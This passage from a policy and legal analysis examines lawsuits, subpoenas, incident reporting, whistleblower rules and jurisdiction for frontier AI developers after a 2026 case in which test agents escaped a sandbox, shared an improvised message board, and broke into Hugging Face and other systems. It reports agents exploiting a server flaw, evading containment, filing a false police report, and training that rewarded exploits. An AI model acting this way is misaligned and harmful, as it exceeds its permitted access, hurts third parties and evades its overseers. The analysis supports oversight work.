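### The suit against five developers

In the most ambitious suit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund seek a freeze on the development of more advanced models. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are suing under the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance. Combining the two may let them avoid the rule that a private person can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. They will still have to show that they lost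 money or property.

The plaintiffs use past events mainly as evidence for a forecast, which a judge could reject even while accepting that the events happened. In their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, they describe agents that hacked private companies, got into government databases and submitted a false police report. They then argue that more powerful systems are likely to do devastating harm and might cause human extinction.

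Suing five companies at once partly answers the objection that defeated Hunt, because the plaintiffs are no longer asking the court to stop one developer while its main American rivals continue. It also weakens OpenAI's complaint about rules for "just one company". But developers in other countries could continue, and it is also unclear whether a state judge could stop work done elsewhere in the United States.

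Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. OpenAI's filing in a Hawaii lawsuit is probably the best guide to their defence. OpenAI argued that nuisance claims "do not apply to potential and abstract harm" from using a lawful product, and that a court could not resolve such policy issues without "subjectively balancing" the interests of a whole society (MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). The first argument is weaker after July 2026 because the harm to Hugging Face was actual and concrete and no customer was using the models, but the second is unaffected.

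### Using executives' words against them

AI companies' leaders have themselves said that their products are dangerous, a claim plaintiffs normally have to hire experts to make. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the November complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in 2025 suggested a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. Florida's lawyers wrote sarcastically that AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" and that the attorney general was answering their "cry for help". They also quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

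The rules of evidence help the plaintiffs here, because a company usually can't exclude its own executives' statements as hearsay. The statements help show that the company knew about a risk, and they make it awkward for its lawyers to call that risk fanciful.

These statements are weaker evidence that the harm is likely and imminent. Altman made his remark months before he co-founded OpenAI, and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Plaintiffs in an earlier suit over OpenAI's data practices quoted it, Courthouse News reported. Amodei gave no date for his 25% estimate. Neither man said that a particular model was about to cause harm, which is what a judge would most want to know. Executives may also exaggerate to advertise their models.

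Using candour in this way may also lead lawyers to tell executives to keep quiet, as they already tell engineers not to mention dangers in emails. A judge could limit this effect by relying more on test results and security alerts.

### The suits against particle colliders

People have gone to court before to stop research they thought might destroy the world. Walter Wagner, who had a background in physics and radiation safety, sued in 1999 and 2000 to stop a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 2008, he and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. They feared it might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

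The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the plaintiffs were right. They had sued under an American environmental law, and she held that it did not apply because the United States had contributed too little of the collider's cost. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal for different reasons. It held that Wagner had no standing because his fear was speculative, and that in any case the American government did not control CERN.

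Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in the same year. It held that even someone who fears the destruction of the Earth must still explain coherently how it would happen. Otherwise, anyone could stop any research by imagining a terrible enough result.

The colliders ran and the Earth survived, so the courts reached the right result. But the American courts ruled on procedural questions about funding and control, and would have ruled the same way if the black hole had been real. The judges could therefore avoid deciding whether the colliders were dangerous, a question they were badly placed to answer.

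The German rule is more useful, and AI plaintiffs are better placed to satisfy it than Wagner was. CERN's physicists could point out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth with comparable or greater energy for billions of years, which is strong evidence that such collisions are safe. No natural experiment offers similar reassurance about advanced AI. CERN also said there was no danger, while several AI executives say there is. No collider had produced even a small black hole, whereas AI agents have already escaped from tests and attacked other companies. The plaintiffs can therefore use real events to explain the first steps towards a disaster, but the later steps, in which a model continues to evade control and does catastrophic damage, still depend on forecasts.

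In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that judges who can't redo the physics can still examine the people who vouch for an experiment's safety. Those people may have a stake in the answer, for example, or a history of mistakes. This approach would suit AI fairly well. A judge who could not say whether a model was dangerous could still ask whether anyone independent had checked the developer's reassurances. A finding like METR's, that Anthropic's argument for low risk was inadequate, is hardly grounds for a shutdown, but it might justify an order for more testing.

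### A judge instead of a legislature

The best argument for using the courts is that they are already available. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December, and while Congress can leave a bill in committee, a judge must rule on a valid case. The plaintiffs also say they are not asking for new law. The privacy group EPIC expresses this view in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*: "No law has an AI exemption."

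A court also must hear both sides. Each side can challenge the other's experts, the judge has to give reasons, and the loser can appeal. Anthropic had no hearing before the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June. An injunction after a hearing would have been fairer, though slower.

The argument against a court-ordered halt is that one judge would set technology policy for the whole country. Florida's case is in Highlands County, a mostly rural area whose voters have no more claim to decide the future of AI than voters elsewhere. Nine states are suing in separate court systems, and the judges could issue conflicting orders. Many people a halt would affect, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI might help discover, would not be represented in any of the cases.

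The US Supreme Court took this objection seriously in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), in which several states wanted federal judges to limit power companies' carbon emissions. The court refused, observing that an expert agency was better equipped than individual judges to set such limits. But Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to set them. It has given no agency comparable power over frontier models, so the case gives AI developers weaker support. They could argue instead that California's legislature considered the danger when it passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. California courts won't use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has expressly permitted, but SB 53 does not expressly permit a developer to release a dangerous model.

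The objection to judges setting policy is strongest against a general halt, because the case for a halt depends almost entirely on contested forecasts about models that do not exist yet. The objection is much weaker against an order requiring a developer to run hacking tests only on isolated machines, or to have an outsider check its containment before resuming the tests. Such an order would rest on an intrusion that has already happened and might well happen again, and it would burden the developer far less than a pause. A court would need help to enforce the order, but judges have for decades appointed outside monitors to oversee prisons and police departments.

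## Who can find out what happened

Anyone who wanted to know what a model did, including a court-appointed monitor, would have to start with the developer's records. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it in July 2026, and found out only because OpenAI searched its own files. Legislators who wait for demonstrated harm are therefore often waiting for evidence that only the developer has. If the developer keeps no logs, or never reads them, a model can do damage that nobody traces to it.

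### What opens an inquiry

Outsiders can obtain those records in several ways, but most of these work only after something has gone wrong, and few lead to a full public account.

| Means | What opens it | Who sees the results | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to California under SB 53 | A critical safety incident, as the developer judges it | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials | A yearly anonymised summary |
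| State subpoena | An attorney general's suspicion that someone broke state law | The attorney general's staff | Usually little, unless the state sues or settles |
| Federal Trade Commission demand | Suspicion of unfair or deceptive practices | The commission's staff | Usually little, unless it brings a case |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | A plaintiff with a claim | The parties and the judge | Whatever reaches the court file unsealed |
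| Whistleblower | An employee's reasonable belief that there is a danger or a breach | Officials or managers | Usually nothing, unless officials act |
| Inquiry the company commissions | The company's decision | Investigators it chooses | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Evaluators inside the company | An agreement, with no incident needed | The evaluators | Their report, minus redactions |

An incident report provides the least information, since SB 53 requires little more than a date and a few sentences. According to the act's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also send reports, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review those from developers. That part of the act doesn't let the office demand logs or question staff.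 The White House's October demand that AI companies disclose incidents immediately is broader, but TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that it came with no stated penalty.

Officials may also be unable to share what they receive. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but Arnold and Llerena complain that some states restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal use. Officials in Illinois might then be unable to pass on a warning sign that matters to national security. They point out that the EU's AI Act allows European officials to share confidential information with other countries under agreements that protect it.

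### The subpoenas and the federal inquiry

A subpoena covers much more than an incident report. On 20 August Alabama ordered OpenAI to answer 16 requests by 14 September. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) covers every document about the July attack and the tests that led to it, all material on the unreleased model involved, and every other case in which an OpenAI model broke into a computer. OpenAI also had to preserve its records and, if a document no longer existed, say who had destroyed it and why. That instruction is useful here because OpenAI's staff erased the agents' message board when they rebuilt a server in early July.

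Alabama's requests are broader than their legal basis, the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which is a consumer-protection law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the requests mentions consumers in Alabama. OpenAI could argue that a state can't use a law against deceiving consumers to investigate a laboratory test that involved no purchases. The subpoena also states no penalty for ignoring it.

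California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation. He was demanding information about an attack that another part of the state government had decided OpenAI did not have to report. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

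The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The commission also plans to make senior executives testify. It took its first steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* in The Indian Express.

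The FTC can investigate a company before anyone has been harmed. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the commission could investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. But the investigation must concern unfair or deceptive practices, and a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. A false claim that a chatbot is safe easily falls within these limits. An agent that breaks into another company during an internal test does so less clearly, unless its developer had told customers that its testing was secure.

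Private plaintiffs have a harder time starting an investigation. Once they have sued, they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so the non-profit that sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face may learn things that no official has published. But California law does not let people use discovery before a lawsuit to find out whether they have a claim, and a company that does not know whose agent attacked it has nobody to sue. Even a successful plaintiff may have to keep the documents secret under a court order, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes them public.

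### What voluntary answers leave out

Legislators can also question companies at hearings. On 10 August, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a witness to a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees. The agenda, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), allotted the two companies a total of 50 minutes. OpenAI's John Lindsay blamed the attack on "three unusual conditions": the agents' improvised message board, an unusually persistent model, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he does not mention the warnings that OpenAI's staff had received in May and June, which the company disclosed 16 days after the hearing. Lindsay did say that the investigation was unfinished, but a legislator who relied on his account would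 have thought that the attack came without warning.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the witnesses that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. She asked who should be liable when a model attacks someone without a human directing it, and both witnesses said policy was not their field. Mission Local reported that members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI for records got little. An individual member can't compel a company to answer, although a committee can.

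Lindsay also told the hearing that OpenAI did not want to "mark our own homework". It had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help with its response and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the agents. But OpenAI's terms excluded its own safeguards and response from the study. That left what Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had supported SB 1047, called "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

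In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions an investigator should ask about the attack, taking some from the researcher Stephen Casper. OpenAI answered many of them in its technical report of 26 August, which Axios summarised.

| Question | What OpenAI had disclosed by the end of August | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it to escape the sandbox? | The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a software server | Yes |
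| Did prompts or incentives encourage the behaviour? | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar exploits | Mostly |
| How did the models differ from public ones? | OpenAI had turned off the hacking filters, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage | Partly |
| How did OpenAI detect the attack, and how quickly? | An alert on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began | Yes |
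| How hard was it to stop? | OpenAI shut down the tests once it knew | Yes |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Staff had seen agents on the internet in May and received an alert in June | Partly |
| How quickly did it warn the victims? | It contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on 20 July, and said agents had also reached accounts at other services | Partly |
| Was the test environment secure enough? | Early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" | Only in OpenAI's own judgement |

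OpenAI was fairly open about what the agents did but much less open about whether its managers had acted reasonably, which a court would need to know to find the company negligent. Its account of earlier incidents was also incomplete. The public did not hear about the June intrusion into an Australian government website until 23 September.

Arnold and Llerena also asked how and when testing would resume. Lindsay said at the hearing that OpenAI would restart tests only once it was comfortable with the security, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

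### Whistleblowers and resident evaluators

People inside a company can report things that no outsider would know to ask about. SB 53 protects some of them when they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also offer a channel for anonymous internal reports.

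But the act covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualified. An engineer who maintains software servers might be the first to notice agents leaving each other notes, but the act probably would not protect her. A separate California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a near miss may not break any law.

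An investigation can put employees who raise safety concerns in an awkward position. In its subpoena, Alabama told OpenAI to identify every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. This would give investigators a very good list of witnesses, but it would also require the company to compile a list of its internal critics, some of whom may have spoken up assuming that nobody outside would learn their names. Earlier in August, 15 attorneys general, including Alabama's, had sent OpenAI a letter asking it to ensure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). Such a promise would do little for employees whose concerns aren't legally protected.

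Evaluators who work inside a company can examine unreleased models before anything has gone wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

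OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away or tell them which accounts to ignore. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. But METR can publish its findings, whereas American law makes most of bank examiners' findings confidential.

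METR deals with redactions partly by telling readers when its conclusions depend on something they can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of that material. The examples that Anthropic withheld in October were the ones that lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring, so a redaction may remove what a regulator would most want to know.

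The FTC also plans to demand information from METR, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. This would give the commission a source other than the companies. It might also make companies more careful about what they show evaluators, because anything an evaluator writes down could be used as evidence against them.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

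A developer that finds a danger may have to report it, and the finding helps to prove in a later lawsuit that the developer knew. A developer that never looks avoids both problems, which reduces the incentive to look.

Suppose that a test of a company's containment costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, which would cost $2 million to fix. If the company leaves the flaw alone, there is a 20% chance that an agent gets out and does $100 million of damage to other people. Skipping the test then causes an average loss of

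0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million = $2 million

while testing costs an average of

$1 million + 0.1 × $2 million = $1.2 million

Society is better off if the company tests. But suppose victims win only half the time when the company did not know about the flaw. Skipping the test then costs the company $1 million on average, which is less than testing costs it. If the company must also report any flaw it finds, and each report costs it $10 million in delays and lost business, the average cost of testing rises to $2.2 million.

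A court could make companies that skipped the test pay for all the damage. This would raise the cost of skipping to $2 million, which is still less than the cost of testing. Alternatively, the state could keep reports confidential. If this cut the cost of a report to $3 million, testing would cost $1.5 million, still more than the $1 million cost of skipping without the change in liability. The company tests only under both changes together, when testing costs $1.5 million and skipping costs $2 million.

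The same reasoning applies to writing things down. Alabama asked for every document about concerns that OpenAI's staff had raised, so employees at other companies may decide to raise theirs by telephone instead of in writing. The letter from the 15 attorneys general warned OpenAI that a court could punish it for failing to preserve records, but the duty to preserve them generally begins only when a company can foresee a lawsuit. Before then, a company can usually delete its logs after a few weeks. Anthropic found in late July that one of its models had broken into an organisation in April. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 60 days, it would probably never have found out.

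### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to require the test, so that a company can't gain by skipping it. Legislators would also have to set a minimum standard, or companies could comply by running a test too weak to find anything. SB 53 requires only summaries of "any assessments" of internal use, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to submit.

Regular reports would help too. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that a fixed schedule removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release. A fixed schedule also makes filing a report less of an admission, because every company has to file whether or not it has bad news.

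Companies risk less by being candid when their reports are confidential, and California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law. But confidentiality also means that the public and the victims learn less, and other developers may not hear about a flaw they share. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, told the California hearing that the company had checked its own logs because OpenAI's attack had become public. A confidential report to a state office would not have prompted that check unless officials had passed on the warning.

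Legal protection for companies that report in good faith is the most controversial remedy. A company could report every flaw promptly, fix none of them and then cite its reports as a defense when someone got hurt. To prevent this, a legislature could protect the report but not the facts in it. A victim could not show the report to a jury, but could still obtain the logs and use them to prove carelessness. This would protect companies less than full immunity, and some would probably not report flaws.

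### The aviation comparison

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for 50 years. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

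In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential system for reporting near misses in 1976. NASA runs the system because it can't punish pilots. It removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The system has received more than two million reports.

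A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes to find their cause. It can't fine anyone. Federal law bars its conclusions from lawsuits for damages, but victims can generally still use the facts its investigators collect. Finding the cause is therefore separate from assigning blame, and neither prevents the other.

AI companies would have to keep much better records for investigators to find out what happened. Airlines must preserve a crashed plane's recorders and wreckage, and AI developers would need a similar duty to preserve logs, prompts and the exact version of the model. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government modelled on air crash investigators, lacked such records when it examined a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2023. Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained a crucial key, and said it no longer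 had the logs that might have shown how. The board also had no power to demand documents, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

Investigators would also need access to unreleased models. They could rerun the same model a thousand times with one instruction changed and see whether it still tried to escape, an advantage over air crash investigators, who cannot repeat a crash. OpenAI did something similar when it repeated its hacking test with the safeguards in place for customers. An independent body could do this only if the company kept the model and handed over the test environment. It would also need enough computing power, and tools that could read thousands of transcripts without relying on the model under investigation.

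Two differences from aviation are harder to fix. An intrusion, unlike a plane crash, can go unnoticed for months, so an AI investigator would depend on companies to search their own logs. Removing names from reports keeps pilots anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so almost anyone could guess which one had filed a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. California's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, may therefore have to be so vague that other developers learn little from them.

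Protection on the FAA's terms would still have let OpenAI report its agents' first unauthorised access to the internet in May without fear of a penalty. Other developers could then have checked their own tests two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The same terms would probably not have covered what staff did after the alert on 27 June, when they knew that agents were moving through the network and let the test continue.

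## Whether such laws move AI research elsewhere

A state can demand reports, tests or logs only from companies it has power over. Opponents of early rules argue that if lawmakers impose duties or liability because of what a model might do, AI developers will move their research to another state or country, and the place they left will still face the risk. An agent that escapes in Nevada can attack a Californian hospital as easily as one that escapes in San Francisco.

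Opponents of SB 1047 often made this argument in August 2024, while California's legislature was considering the bill. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". OpenAI (2024) also predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". In a later letter, also published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren and a colleague argued that restricting the release of powerful open models in California would not remove the risk, because someone could publish them in another state and Californians could still get them.

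Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that its duties would apply to any developer that did business in California, wherever it trained its models. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he wrote that a company could avoid them only by giving up all its business in the world's fifth-largest economy. He added that people had made the same prediction about California's data-privacy law and had been wrong.

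Suppose a rule costs a developer $50 million a year, moving its laboratory would cost $1 billion, and its Californian customers bring in $2 billion a year in profit. If the rule applies only to models trained in California, moving pays for itself in 20 years. If it applies to everyone who does business there, escaping it would mean giving up $2 billion a year to save $50 million. But if the rule kept the company's best model off the market everywhere, costing it $5 billion a year, abandoning California would be cheaper. Wiener's reply is therefore strong when the rule is cheap and the market is large, but weaker when the rule imposes a halt or the state is small.

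### What a company can avoid by moving

A law needs some connection to the company it governs, and each kind of connection gives the company a different way out.

| Connection | How a company could avoid it | What would move |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Train the model in a data centre elsewhere | Computers, and perhaps researchers |
| Place of incorporation | Reincorporate in another state | Paperwork |
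| Place of sale | Stop serving customers there | Access to the product |
| Place of injury | Keep its assets out of the victims' reach | Money |

Lofgren's warning about incorporation was the weaker half of her argument, because a company that reincorporated in Nevada but still served Californians would have had the same obligations under SB 1047.

SB 53, the law California passed instead, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, without specifying a location. Read literally, it covers a laboratory in Tokyo that has never had a Californian customer. The state's courts would probably not apply it that broadly, because they presume that state statutes do not govern conduct entirely outside California. But they would have little trouble applying it to a company that sells to Californians. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023),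 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of them in other states. OpenAI could therefore move every training run to Texas and still have to comply with SB 53.

The EU's AI Act similarly applies to developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that closed its Paris laboratory but kept its French customers would still have to comply.

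Florida has requested an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside approval, which would be harder to enforce. A Florida court has power over OpenAI because the company serves Floridians, and moving the laboratory would not change that. But the court could much more easily stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT in Florida than from training models in California. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change what it lawfully did in other states. OpenAI would presumably argue that Florida was trying to do the same. But judges sometimes order companies to act outside the state, so OpenAI might not win that argument.

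### Models that never reach a customer

A law tied to sales works less well when a developer uses a model only inside the company. SB 53 partly solves this because its duties fall on the developer, not on each product. A large developer that sells only an old model in California must still send the state regular risk summaries for the new model it uses internally. Those summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

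SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out a developer that sells nothing. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Such a company could train very powerful models without reaching the revenue threshold, so it could avoid those duties without leaving California.

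It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models, but Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out how it might. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. According to an introductory passage, this includes building the model into the developer's own AI system and putting that system into service. Developers usually give an internal model tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system, so the duties might apply once staff in Europe use it. Pistillo also considers a company that runs a research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff. The Act might cover that system too, because it applies to foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU.

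The same introductory passage supports the opposite view. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research done before a model is put on the market or into service, and systems built solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the scientific exemption would not cover a model that helps design a company's next product, but considers the overall question open.

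If a developer thinks the law covers an internal model only when staff in Europe use it, the easiest way to avoid the law is to keep those staff from using the model. Some research jobs could then leave Europe, even if the company kept selling there.

Liability for injuries is harder to avoid by moving, because an escaped agent can do damage anywhere, and European courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. American victims face an extra obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that a state's courts can't hear a case against an outsider just because the victim has ties to the state. An Illinois hospital attacked by an agent from a Nevada laboratory with no business in Illinois might have to sue in Nevada. If the laboratory were abroad, the hospital might be unable to collect the money even if it won.

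### What developers have done

Moving research, delaying a product and moving a headquarters have different costs. The evidence of product delays is much better than the evidence of research moving, and no frontier developer seems to have named SB 53 or the AI Act as its reason for moving a laboratory.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after California's SB 53 passed. Six weeks after Governor Newsom signed it, Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres, starting in Texas and New York. These locations are poor evidence that SB 53 drove investment out of California, because New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, and developers choose sites mainly for electricity and land. Construction of OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, began more than a year before SB 53 became law.

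The European evidence is also mixed. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, but companies open such offices largely to win customers. OpenAI chose Zurich, outside the EU, for a research office in 2024, but this was more likely because the three researchers it had just hired from Google DeepMind already worked there than because of EU law. The head of Mistral, France's leading AI developer, asked the EU in July 2025 to delay the Act for two years, but his company stayed in Paris.

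None of this rules out that the laws had an effect. A fair test would compare where laboratories grew with where they would have grown without the laws, which are too recent for that. Wiener's point about the privacy law doesn't rule out an effect either, since California could have remained the centre of the industry while losing some of its growth.

Privacy and competition law caused most of the well-known delays in AI releases. Lofgren cited Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release some of its most advanced models in the EU. Meta had been arguing with privacy regulators about training on Europeans' posts. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU nearly four months later than in the United States and Britain, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for about five months and blamed a competition law. The research did not move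 in any of these cases.

Companies have also made threats they did not carry out. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California because state officials might block its conversion into a for-profit business. California's attorney general then let the conversion go ahead, and OpenAI promised to stay.

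The clearest example of a headquarters moving because of a law involved a California law about schools rather than AI safety. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing the new law, which stopped schools from requiring teachers to tell parents about a child's gender identity. The following month he supported SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill.

### Evidence from other industries

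Economists have measured how pollution rules affect where companies build factories. Under the Clean Air Act, American counties with dirty air must impose stricter rules than counties with clean air. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson, in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000), found that the stricter rules cut the number of new plants in heavily polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Companies could often build in a cleaner county instead and still sell to the same customers.

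Moves abroad were much smaller. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found that the act led the multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The two studies suggest that companies are more willing to move to another county than to another country. SB 53 would probably cause less relocation than the pollution rules did, because those rules applied where a company made its goods, so a company could avoid them by moving.

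A closer comparison for research is the limit that President George W. Bush placed on federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research in August 2001. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to estimate how much of this research Americans would otherwise have done. American output fell 35% to 40% short of that estimate, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners then led a recovery. A restriction can therefore substantially reduce a country's research for a few years without driving it away for good. But Bush withdrew money from university scientists, while SB 53 requires paperwork from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its effect should be far smaller. A ban on training larger models could have a greater effect than SB 53.

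A law can also reduce innovation without driving research elsewhere. The EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, applies to any company that handles the data of people in Europe. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that it led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many of those apps came from small developers, to whom frontier-model laws mostly don't apply. Still, the study suggests that a law covering every company that serves a market, wherever it is based, may prevent relocation but lose some of the benefits of research.

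### Uncertainty

Companies may dislike an uncertain rule more than a strict one. NetChoice, an association of technology companies, complained separately in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) about the bill's compliance costs and about "broad regulatory uncertainty as to which models are in scope". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed letting a new state agency change the computation threshold from 2027, so a developer planning a laboratory in 2024 could not have known which of its later models the law would cover.

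Suppose one state is certain to impose a cost of $100 million a year, and another has a 10% chance of imposing a cost of $1 billion a year. The expected cost is the same, but a company about to sign a 15-year lease would probably choose the first state, because it could budget for the cost. It might also wait to choose until the second state decided whether to impose the cost.

Uncertainty can drive researchers away before any rule exists. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist, announced in July 2001 that he was leaving San Francisco for Cambridge in England, where he could count on public support for his work. President Bush announced his limits on federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research the following month.

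This counts against vague triggers more than against early rules. Leicht thinks that if-then rules are especially prone to the problem, because developers can't tell when a condition that depends on an expert panel's judgement will be met, while a precise test gives them a reason to game it. But companies also lack certainty when there is no statute. Anthropic had no published threshold to plan around when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. A clear law with advance notice might have worried investors less.

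### Competition with China

The argument about China is that American rules would slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carried on, so the most capable models would eventually come from a country where American law has no force. This could happen even if American developers did not move to China, which few people expect them to do. OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2024, when it asked for federal rules instead of state ones so that the United States could keep its advantage over China. If the argument is right, strict American rules could increase the danger to Americans, because a Chinese model could escape and attack American hospitals after American developers had lost the lead that might have helped them defend against it.

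How much this matters depends on how much a rule slows research. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead and a rule slows them by 5%. They would lose about 18 days a year, so their lead would last about 13 years. A six-month pause would use up most of that lead. The argument is therefore strong against a unilateral pause and weak against incident reports, which should slow research by much less than 5%. The argument would be stronger if models did most of the research on their successors, because an early delay could then grow.

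China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security before release. Those rules deal mostly with political content, so they may do little to stop a model from escaping, but they slow Chinese developers down.

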